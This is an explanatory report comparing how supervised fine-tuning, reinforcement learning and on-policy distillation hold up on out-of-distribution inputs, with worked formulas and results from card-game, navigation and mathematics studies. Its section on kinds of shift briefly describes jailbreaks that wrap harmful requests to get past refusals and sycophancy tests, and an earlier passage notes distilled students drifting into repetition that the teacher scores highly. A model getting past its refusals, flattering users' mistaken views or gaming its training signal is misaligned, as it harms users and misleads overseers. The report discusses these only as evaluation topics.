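# Comparing out-of-distribution robustness of supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning

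## The three training methods and what counts as a distribution shift

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems, refuse some requests and operate software tools. Much of this later training uses three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce fixed example responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses and raises the probability of those that earn more reward. On-policy distillation (OPD) also has the model, called the student, write its own text, but a second model, the teacher, scores every piece of it.

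All three methods can raise a model's score on problems like those it trained on (in-distribution problems), but the gain may not hold on inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known answer in its title. But SFT and RL differ in several respects at once, and inputs can differ from the training data in many ways, so the scores are hard to interpret without first separating the differences between the methods and the kinds of shift being tested.

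### Tokens and states

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A complete response produced this way is called a rollout.

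*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) uses "state" to mean the prompt plus everything generated so far. For a model that uses tools, the state also includes the tool outputs so far. Below, π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to token yₜ in state sₜ.

This definition matters because each token the model picks becomes part of the next state, so one odd choice early in a solution can lead to text unlike any training example. Nie notes that writing "12" after sound reasoning and writing "12" after muddled reasoning are different predictions, even though the token is the same. Training therefore changes both what the model does in a given state and which states it reaches.

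### One step of SFT

The trainer takes a prompt and an example response, written earlier by a person or by another model. At each position the model receives the prompt and the example's tokens up to that point, and the trainer reads off the probability it gives to the example's next token. The loss adds up the negative logarithms:

L(SFT) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ), with yₜ and sₜ taken from the example

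A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. Tokens to which the model gave low probability dominate the update, whether or not they matter to the task. A stray "therefore" adds as much to the loss as an equally unlikely operator in an equation.

The model generates no text during supervised fine-tuning. Every state it trains on comes from a correct response it didn't write, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

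### One step of RL

Most of the recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in that work), and each response gets a reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version common for mathematics, where a checking program awards 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The trainer then compares each response with its siblings:

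Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This number is the advantage. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If only one response in eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update.

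The full objective, which training maximizes, has two safety catches:

J(GRPO) = average over responses and tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − β·KL(model, reference model)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once ρ leaves a narrow band around 1. The last term, KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model (usually the model before RL), and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

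*DeepSeekMath* also shows that SFT and RL have similar update rules. Each update is a sum over tokens of a coefficient times the gradient of the token's log-probability. SFT sets the coefficient to 1 for every token. RL sets it to the advantage plus a correction for the KL term, which can be negative, so RL can make a token less likely as well as more likely.

The label "RL" covers different algorithms and training setups. Chu and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate network to estimate the baseline that GRPO gets from the group average. An "RL model" in these comparisons is also often an SFT model trained further with RL, because a model that cannot produce the expected answer format earns hardly any reward. Chu and colleagues ran some SFT before RL for this reason.

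### One step of OPD

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an AI company, builds OPD out of the same machinery. The student writes responses, exactly as in RL. The trainer then runs the teacher once over the finished text and records the probability that the teacher gives to each token the student chose. Each token gets its own advantage:

advantage of token yₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | sₜ)

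The number is positive where the teacher finds the token likelier than the student did, and negative where it finds the token less likely. An ordinary RL update follows. On average, this lowers the loss

L(OPD) = average over the student's own responses of Σₜ KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) in state sₜ

and the trainer treats the sampled text as fixed, so the update does not try to steer the student towards states where agreement comes easily.

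In one example from the post, the student treats a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The heavy penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because, given the preceding arithmetic, the teacher also assigns it the highest probability. An RL reward would have marked the whole response as a failure without locating the error.

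Scoring every token has its own weaknesses. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that pushing down a bad token does not tell the student what to write instead, so a good alternative that the student almost never samples gets little direct help. Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary fixes this but takes more computation. They also warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading scores once the student's text has gone wrong. Sources differ somewhat on how much this matters. Thinking Machines call the signal "unhackable", because a student close to the teacher must be doing what the teacher rates as probable. Yet Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, found that small students drifted into repeating phrases, which the teacher scored highly, and they mixed some of the teacher's token choices into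 the sampling to stop it. Both can be right, since a repeated phrase really is probable once it has appeared several times.

The idea behind OPD predates language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that lets a learner act, collects an expert's choice for every situation the learner reached, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. DAgger was designed to stop errors from compounding. A learner that errs at a rate of ε per step in situations the expert reaches can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own (10 mistakes in 100 steps if ε is 0.001). Gu and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2023, as did *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023). Thinking Machines published the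 recipe above two years later.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two probability distributions, and it gives different answers depending on which distribution does the weighting. With P for the teacher and Q for the student:

forward KL = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

reverse KL = Σ Q · ln(Q/P)

Take a state with only two possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the student gives them (0.9, 0.1).

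forward KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

reverse KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

(A nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms.) The student gives too little probability to a token that the teacher would write half the time, and forward KL is more sensitive to that than reverse KL. If the student moves to (0.99, 0.01), forward KL rises to 1.61 while reverse KL reaches only 0.64, and with this teacher reverse KL can never pass 0.69, however lopsided the student becomes. With a teacher at (0.99, 0.01) and a student at (0.5, 0.5), the student puts half its probability on a token the teacher would hardly ever write, and reverse KL is now the larger of the two, at 1.61.

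Forward KL is large when the student assigns low probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce, and reverse KL is large when the student often produces outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. The difference matters when the student is too small to match the teacher fully. Gu and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across the peaks and the low-probability regions between them, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on a major peak. Forward KL is therefore usually called mode-covering, and reverse KL mode-seeking.

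In the OPD step of the two-token example, the student samples the first token 90% of the time, with an advantage of ln(0.5/0.9), about −0.59, and the second token 10% of the time, with an advantage of ln(0.5/0.1), about +1.61. The average advantage is −0.37, the negative of the reverse KL.

SFT also fits the scheme. Minimizing its loss amounts to minimizing forward KL from the distribution of the example data to the model, as nrehiew works out in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*. Either direction of KL can be used with either fixed text or the student's own text, although people tend to pair forward KL with fixed text, as in SFT, and reverse KL with the student's own. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their basic on-policy loss with forward KL, and Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, treat the KL direction and the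 source of the text as separate settings and try every combination.

### Who writes the text, and what signal it gets

Two relatives of these methods come up often. Off-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher on text that the student did not write, usually the teacher's own. With access to the teacher's probabilities, a common loss is

L(off-policy) = average over the teacher's responses of Σₜ KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) in state sₜ

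and without that access the student simply does SFT on the teacher's text, which is why some authors use the two names interchangeably. In self-distillation the teacher is the same model as the student with something extra in its prompt, for instance a worked solution. The deployed model will not have that solution in front of it, so training moves the effect of seeing it into the weights.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Signal |
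|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model, before training | The example's next token, at every position |
| Off-policy distillation | Usually the teacher | The teacher's probabilities for each token, or only its tokens |
| OPD | The student, during training | The teacher's probabilities for each token |
| Self-distillation | Usually the student | Probabilities for each token from the same model with extra information |
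| RL | The model itself, during training | One reward per response |

SFT and RL differ in both columns of the table, the source of the training text and the density of the signal. When RL comes out ahead, there are therefore at least two possible explanations, and comparing only SFT and RL can't distinguish between them. OPD helps separate them because it shares its source of text with RL and its density of signal with SFT. Piskorz and colleagues isolate the effect of the text's source by writing off-policy distillation and OPD as one objective and changing only which model generates the text.

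The distinctions in the first column are a matter of degree, though. Rejection sampling, one of the methods in *DeepSeekMath*, collects responses from the starting model, discards the wrong ones and does SFT on the rest. Those responses come from the current model when training begins, but after many updates they come from an outdated version of it. Song and Zheng reserve "strict" on-policy training for text from the current student, and they add that new teacher scores on an old response do not make the response itself current.

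### Kinds of shift

A test can depart from the training data in several directions, and a method that copes with one departure may fail at another.

The card game in Chu and colleagues is a clear example of a changed rule. The model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt includes the new rule. In a navigation task, the researchers train the model to give compass directions ("northeast") and test it with relative ones ("slightly left"). They also change appearances while keeping the rules the same, switching from black suits to red or from one city's streets to another's.

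One kind of distribution shift is a test on harder problems that follow the same rules. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic problems whose difficulty is the number of operations. Pretraining covered 2 to 10 operations, later training covered 11 to 14, and the test covered 15 to 17. They also trained on grade-school word problems and tested on competition mathematics, which is clearly harder, though there is no unit for measuring how much harder.

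Tests of combined skills require two abilities that the model learned separately. For example, a student model learns coding from one dataset and reading long documents from another, and is then tested on questions about long stretches of code. Other tests move the model to a new domain, such as from mathematics to science questions, where its performance may depend largely on how similar the two domains are.

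Adversarial prompts are distribution shifts that someone designs. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in wording meant to get past the model's refusals. In a related test, for sycophancy, the prompt includes a user's mistaken opinion, and the model should not change its answer to match. A static attack uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, while an adaptive attack adjusts to the model under test, so a good score against static attacks is weak evidence of robustness to adaptive ones.

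*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates shifts for tool-using agents into changes in the user's request, the tools, what the tools return, and the whole task domain. For example, a tool may keep its function but get a meaningless name such as "Tool_2A3D", keep a familiar name but have a description that forbids using it, or return nothing without an error message. These shifts cascade, unlike a reworded exam question, because a bad call returns a strange result that enters the agent's state, and every later decision depends on it.

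New moral situations are the hardest kind of distribution shift to define and measure. A model might learn how to act in a few hundred workplace conflicts, then be tested in charge of something quite different. There is seldom an answer key, so people or another model must judge its conduct, and the result depends partly on their judgement.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) here means unlike the training under comparison, though pretraining may well have included similar material. For their mathematics averages, Wang and colleagues count a benchmark as in-distribution if all three of their RL-trained teachers scored above 97% of the base model's score, where the base model is the model before the training under comparison. They count the remaining benchmarks as OOD. Thresholds of 95, 96 and 98% would have produced the same grouping, but the rule guarantees some loss by the RL teachers on the OOD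 set. It does not guarantee any loss by the students.

### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

Suppose a base model scores 60 on an unfamiliar test, an SFT version scores 45 and an RL version scores 60. RL left the base model's score unchanged, so the 15-point gap between the two versions comes entirely from the drop SFT caused.

Wang and colleagues distinguish OOD retention, keeping the base model's score, from OOD generalization, exceeding it. Forgetting is a drop below the base model's score on abilities outside the training. Nie measures it as the base score minus the score after training, so a negative value is an improvement. nrehiew trained models to fix bugs while changing as little of the code as possible, then tested generalization on types of bug absent from training and forgetting on a general coding benchmark. If a comparison omits the base model's score, readers cannot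 tell whether the result shows generalization or forgetting.

### Two ratios and where they break

How much of RL's advantage does an intermediate method capture? The recovered share puts a number on it:

recovered share = (method's score − SFT's score) / (RL's score − SFT's score)

If SFT scores 40, RL 60 and OPD 55, OPD recovers 15 of 20 points, or 75%. The distillation ratio concerns the teacher instead:

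distillation ratio = (student's score − base's score) / (teacher's score − base's score)

If the base model scores 40, the teacher 60 and the student 55, the student again achieves 75% of the teacher's gain over the base. This measure is stricter than the student's score as a percentage of the teacher's, which many papers quote. With a base of 90, a teacher of 95 and a student of 92, the student reaches 97% of the teacher's score but only 40% of the teacher's gain.

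The recovered share makes sense only where RL beats SFT. In Nie's small experiment on grade-school mathematics, a gentle SFT run scored 51.2%, RL scored 47.2%, and one OPD student scored 46.6%. The formula gives OPD a share of 115%, even though RL had no advantage to recover and OPD scored lowest. A share above 100% can also be genuine. In the Qwen3 developers' figures, which Thinking Machines reproduce, a model trained by off-policy distillation scored 55.0 on a mathematics competition. Adding RL raised the score to 67.6, and adding OPD instead raised it to 74.4. With the distilled model in SFT's place, the share is 154%. Unlike RL, OPD had a teacher to draw on, so the excess may be due more to the teacher than to the method.

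The distillation ratio doesn't work when the teacher is no better than the base model. On Wang and colleagues' OOD mathematics tests, the RL-trained teachers scored an average of 11.43 points below the base model, and their students scored 8.56 points below it. The ratio is again 75%, but here it measures the students' drop as a share of the teachers' drop, so a lower figure would be better.

Both ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small. One of the five models in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in any test set before safety training. With a baseline that low, a couple of responses scored differently by the judge can change a ratio by tens of percentage points, so the raw rates are more informative.

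## Card game and navigation tests of SFT against RL

Chu and colleagues compared SFT and RL on two tasks in which they could change one rule and leave the rest alone. GeneralPoints is a card game they built, and V-IRL is an existing navigation simulator that uses street-view images of real cities. Each task has a text version and an image version. They used one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (an open model from Meta that takes text and images), for all four versions.

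### The two tasks

In GeneralPoints, the model must reach 24 using each of its four cards exactly once. It lists the cards, then the number each card stands for, then its formula. A solver program ensures that every hand has a solution. In the rule-change test, every hand contains at least one face card, and face cards count as 11, 12 or 13 instead of 10.

Take the hand K, 6, 5, 3. If the king counts as 10, the answer is a plain sum:

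10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24

If the king counts as 13, that sum comes to 27, and a correct answer is

(13 − 5) × (6 − 3) = 8 × 3 = 24

A model that memorized the old rule still writes the first equation. The arithmetic is right, but the hand no longer contains a 10. A model can also read the king correctly as 13 but fail to find an equation, because training never included numbers above 10. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

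The sample prompts in the paper's appendix also contradict themselves. The task description gives the new values, but the output format still counts the face cards as 10. If the real test prompts had the same contradiction, it probably lowered all the scores, most of all for a model already inclined to write 10.

In V-IRL, the model follows written directions along a route, choosing at each point to go forward, turn or stop. The text version describes the landmarks, while the image version shows four street views in which the model must recognize the landmarks itself. The training routes come from a set of 1,000 in New York. The rule-change test replaces compass directions with relative ones, where "left" and "right" mean a 90-degree turn and "slightly left" and "slightly right" mean a 45-degree turn.

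A typical instruction reads "turn right to face northwest". Under the training rule the correct action is "northwest", and under the new rule it is "right". Both words are in the instruction, so the model only has to pick the other one to follow the new rule.

### How the two branches of training differed

After the initial SFT, Chu and colleagues trained one copy of the model with more SFT and another with RL. Their shared starting checkpoint is therefore the base model for this comparison.

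The SFT branch trained on prompts paired with an expert's correct answer. The RL branch used PPO and gave the model five attempts in GeneralPoints and two in V-IRL. After each attempt, a checking program called the verifier returned a reward and a short message, for instance that the formula was incorrect. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts and messages. In GeneralPoints, a correct equation earned 5 points. A legal equation with the wrong total lost 1 point, one using a number not in the hand lost 2, and any other illegal formula lost 3.

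The researchers matched the SFT and RL branches on computation rather than data. They estimated that a model with N weights needs 6N operations for each token it trains on and 2N for each token it processes while generating. In GeneralPoints, they estimated that RL processes about six tokens during generation for every token it trains on, so it needs 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations per training token. At equal computation, the SFT branch therefore trained on about three times as many tokens as the RL branch.

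### Scores under new rules, suits and cities

| Shift | Measure | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, images | Hands solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words, text | Steps correct | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, images | Steps correct | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
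| Black suits to red, images | Hands solved | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New York to other routes worldwide, images | Routes completed | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised the score in every row and SFT lowered it, but the gap between them differed between the two kinds of shift. Under the changed rules, most of the gap comes from SFT's losses. On the text version of V-IRL, the two branches end 90.5 points apart because SFT fell by 79.5 points and RL gained 11. In the other three rule tests, SFT's fall makes up between 65% and 78% of the gap. RL mostly preserved an ability the checkpoint already had, and added a little. In GeneralPoints, the checkpoint had little ability to preserve, and even after RL the model failed on about 85% of hands under the new rule, with five attempts at each.

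The fall to 1.3% probably comes from the model using the wrong words for turns, not from forgetting how to navigate. Going forward is the same action under both rules, so such a model should still get the forward steps right. However, in the sample transcripts a route fails after a wrong action, and the sample routes begin with a turn. A model that keeps answering "northwest" would fail at that turn and never reach the forward steps. Chu and colleagues print a failure in which the SFT model does this.

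Accuracy per step also overstates how well both methods navigate, because completing a route requires every step to be correct. On the image version of V-IRL with the new direction words, neither the SFT model nor the RL model completed more than 1% of routes.

When only the pictures changed and the rules stayed the same, most of the gap between RL and SFT came from RL's improvement. In the colour test, RL gained 17.6 points and SFT lost 9.9. The city test used a published benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities. The percentages correspond to 3 routes completed by the shared checkpoint, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. SFT's decline is only one route, but RL's gain of 11 routes is large even for such a small test. The previous best score on the benchmark was 44%, from a system that combined two models and relied on prompts tailored to a closed OpenAI model.

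Part of the improvement in the image version of GeneralPoints came from better reading of the cards. The model's accuracy at recognizing cards rose during RL and fell during SFT. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few tokens that name the cards. The RL reward also included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading a card, which directly trained the model to read cards accurately.

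SFT also never learned this version of the game well. Ten further runs, with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, showed no upward trend beyond 30% even on the training rule. SFT's poor score on red cards is therefore weak evidence of memorization, since a model that memorized the training task should at least do well on it.

### More attempts and the need for SFT

RL improved more when the model was allowed more attempts. On the text version of GeneralPoints, with equal training computation, RL raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that verification helps RL generalize. The scoring complicates this conclusion, because a hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a model with ten attempts has more chances to find the answer by luck. Most people would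 take "RL" in the paper's title to mean a single attempt, and with one attempt RL barely improved the score. RL would still be ahead of SFT, because SFT's score fell.

RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Every run that applied RL directly to the original Llama model failed to improve. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. In one case, it started writing a Python program to search all the combinations instead of giving an equation. A little SFT fixed the format, so RL could then improve the content of the responses.

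Whether RL needs SFT first depends on the starting model. Chu and colleagues call SFT "essential" for effective RL in their conference abstract, but only "helpful" in the abstract of the paper itself. In the instructions released with their code, they mention that other models might not need it. A model that already follows the format has less need for SFT before RL.

Too much SFT was also a problem. One V-IRL checkpoint was so overtrained that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule, and RL did not restore its score. The model kept giving compass directions. RL therefore needs a starting checkpoint with neither too little SFT nor too much, and the main results come from checkpoints between those extremes.

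### What the comparison leaves mixed together

In these experiments, "RL" combines a starting checkpoint made by SFT, the PPO algorithm, a reward that varies with the type of mistake, and a verifier whose messages let the model try again. The RL branch also trained on far more varied text than the SFT branch, though on fewer tokens. Its prompts included failed equations and corrections, and it could earn a reward for any correct equation, whereas the SFT loss favours the one the expert wrote. The test allowed several attempts with feedback, and only the RL branch had trained in that format.

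Chu and colleagues tested part of this by running SFT on GeneralPoints with imperfect transcripts that included errors and verifier messages, as in RL. The score under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the memorization comes from SFT itself rather than its data. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the errors were not the trained model's own and the rule in the prompt still never varied. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, later traced the collapse largely to that unvarying prompt. The result also depends on when training stops, since Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that the score under the new rule peaks early in SFT and then declines.

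But the RL branch also trained under a single rule. Its reward did not favour reading the sentence about face cards over assuming that they count as 10, yet its score under the new values went up. An unvarying prompt can explain why SFT failed, but not why RL did not fail in the same way.

### From mathematics to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a much wider shift. They trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on science, coding, planning, conversation and following instructions. Their design also avoids some of the confounds in the card game experiment, because RL started from a pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, with no SFT beforehand, and there was no verifier feedback between attempts.

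Both methods used the same set of about 47,000 problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. They made one set of solutions with the larger model's "thinking" mode on, which produces long reasoning, and another with it off. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 responses per problem and a reward for correct answers.

The averages below, worked out from the individual scores, cover four benchmarks in each row. (For RL on other reasoning the paper prints 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

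| Benchmarks | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

On other reasoning tasks, SFT transferred reasonably well. With thinking on, it gained about 15 points over the base model, compared with 21 for RL. Most of SFT's gain came from one planning benchmark, where SFT slightly beat RL (68.6 to 65.4). On coding, SFT scored 21.9, below the base model's 29.7, while RL scored 40.6.

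The non-reasoning row shows the same pattern as the changed rules. About three-quarters of the gap between RL and the thinking SFT model comes from the SFT model's losses. Its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2 to 42.3, while RL scored 70.0. On a benchmark that asks the model to tell factual text from hallucinated text, the SFT model fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing should get about half of such questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the model had largely stopped giving answers in a form the scoring software could use, which is still a failure but not necessarily a loss of knowledge.

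One example in the paper supports the same conclusion. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model produced strings of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", habits from long mathematical solutions. Huan and colleagues counted 158 tokens in the SFT model's response whose rank had changed from the base model's ranking, compared with 14 in the RL model's response. On the instruction-following benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 for the SFT model with thinking off and 0.019 for the RL model.

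They also measured how far the models' average internal activations had moved along the two directions of greatest variation. This distance corresponded less closely to the scores. On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL model's activations had moved by 36.9 and the thinking SFT model's by 38.2, although the models' average scores were 32 points apart.

To compare models from different developers, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

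index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

They compute the index separately for other reasoning tasks and for non-reasoning tasks. A positive index means that an improvement in mathematics came with an improvement elsewhere. The size of the index is less reliable than its sign. For other reasoning, the SFT model with thinking off has an index of 741.5 and the RL model 79.6, even though the RL model had the higher average. The SFT model's index is so large because its mathematics scores rose by only 18% on average, making the denominator small, while its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, making the numerator very large.

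The signs of the index are more useful. In their audit of publicly available models, all nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, and five of the six RL models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, about the same as the SFT model LIMO-32B at −6.7.

The two groups started from different kinds of models, so this comparison supports RL less strongly than it appears to. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which could already converse and follow instructions and so had more abilities to lose. All six RL models began as plain pretrained models. A fairer comparison is between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same broader set of questions, which included chemistry and business. The non-reasoning index was 38.9 for the RL model and −56.6 for the SFT model, so different starting points can't fully explain the gap.

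In the controlled experiment, SFT and RL differed in more than the training signal. SFT used a learning rate 50 times RL's, which may have contributed to its larger drift from the base model. SFT also trained on solutions from a different model, and RL had many more responses to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design and closed the gap between the methods by matching the number of responses. RL's lead also does not always extend so far from the training material. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), it was concentrated on problems close to the training ones, and the methods performed similarly on distant ones.

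## How the demonstrations affect the gap between SFT and RL

The SFT models in the experiments above were trained on prompts that always gave the same rule, or on solutions written by another model. Their poor scores on unfamiliar inputs could come from the SFT loss itself or from those examples. Changing the examples while keeping the loss fixed can help separate the two causes. Lin and colleagues did this for changed rules and harder puzzles, and Hou and colleagues did it for transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

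### Scoring answers by the old rule

Lin and colleagues used two games, the GeneralPoints card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The Sokoban training set had 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the next move on a path that a search program had found. Every puzzle had one box on a 6×6 grid, and every prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The test puzzles were no harder, but their moves had new names (the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or arbitrary symbols such as "&" for down), which were explained in the prompt.

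After SFT, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names and Llama solved 92%, but neither solved any with the new names. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake environment", in which the prompt gives the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model should do about as well there as in training if it ignores the new names, and fail if it follows the prompt. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%. On GeneralPoints, Llama solved 71% of hands under the training values, none when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake version.

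So the models could still solve the puzzles, but they no longer used the sentence that named the moves. That sentence was identical in every training prompt, so using it could never lower the loss. Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models' answers used the permitted names, whether or not the answers were correct. The rate was high early in training and then fell quickly, which means SFT removed an ability the models already had.

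Qwen on GeneralPoints doesn't fit this account. It solved 61% of hands under the training values, about a quarter when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and only 1% in the fake version. It was not tied to the training values, so most of its errors must have another cause.

### Varied prompts and step-by-step examples

If the problem is that the prompt never changes, varying it should help. For each Sokoban example, the researchers picked four random words to stand for the four moves and explained them in the prompt. For GeneralPoints, they trained with several sets of card values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with examples that include step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table gives Qwen's success rates in percent.

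| Test | Answers only | Varied prompts | Reasoning | Both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Moves named by numbers | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| Moves named by arbitrary symbols | 0 | 84 | 22 | 100 | 55 |
| 10×10 grid with two boxes | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| GeneralPoints, as in training | 61 | 78 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Face cards count as 7 | 25 | 70 | 90 | 93 | 87 |
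| Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 6 | 7 | 86 | 89 | 80 |
| Five cards instead of four | 0 | 1 | 26 | 29 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost entirely fixed the failures with renamed moves, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. They did very little for harder problems or for the test that Chu and colleagues used, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. That test also requires arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers above 10. Step-by-step examples raised the score on it from 6% to 86% with an unvaried prompt. The best-known failure of SFT therefore seems to be due more to the missing reasoning than to the unvarying prompt, although Lin and colleagues emphasize the prompt more.

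This makes sense because an answer-only example requires the model to produce a working formula without first searching for one. With step-by-step reasoning, the model can try a combination, see that it comes to 27 and misses the target, and try another.

The comparison with RL is less convincing than it looks in the table. The published results include no RL run with varied prompts, so the "both" column had an advantage over RL. With unvaried prompts, SFT on reasoning examples beat RL by a few points on most versions of GeneralPoints but did clearly worse on the arbitrary Sokoban symbols. The Sokoban reward gave full credit only for the move that the search program had chosen, even though a position can have several good moves. Llama reached only 43% on the standard Sokoban puzzles after RL, so its RL run had hardly learned the task. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's checkpoint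 by its average over the test scores, which inflates every method's results and probably helps most where scores rise and then collapse during training.

The reasoning examples themselves depend on RL. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on the same games, then sampled 16 responses per prompt from it and kept the correct ones. The results with varied prompts alone don't depend on RL in this way, because a search program wrote those answers. But varied prompts alone did not help with harder problems.

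RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, so Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to its starting point by penalizing the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones. With the strongest penalty, Llama's scores on the renamed Sokoban moves rose from 0 to between 48% and 67%, while its score on the original puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. On GeneralPoints, even the weakest penalty cut the score with the values used in training from 71% to 56%. The penalty preserved some of the model's ability to follow instructions, but the model also learned less of the task.

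### Matching the number of responses

The second study concerns a different imbalance, in the number of responses to each problem. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for roughly one pass through 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of general reasoning, which cover science, planning, common sense and other subjects.

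They then ran SFT on the same problems with datasets of increasing size, each matched to the RL run in a different respect.

| What the SFT data matches | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| The problems, with one correct response each | about 15,000 |
| The problems that RL solved at least once, with one correct response each | about 10,000 |
| The correct responses to each problem | 39,623 |
| All responses to each problem, right and wrong | 138,264 |

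The responses came from either Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, or the RL-trained model from the same experiment. With one response per problem, SFT on either source roughly equalled RL in mathematics (50.3 and 51.3), so any difference on general reasoning reflects how far the training carried over.

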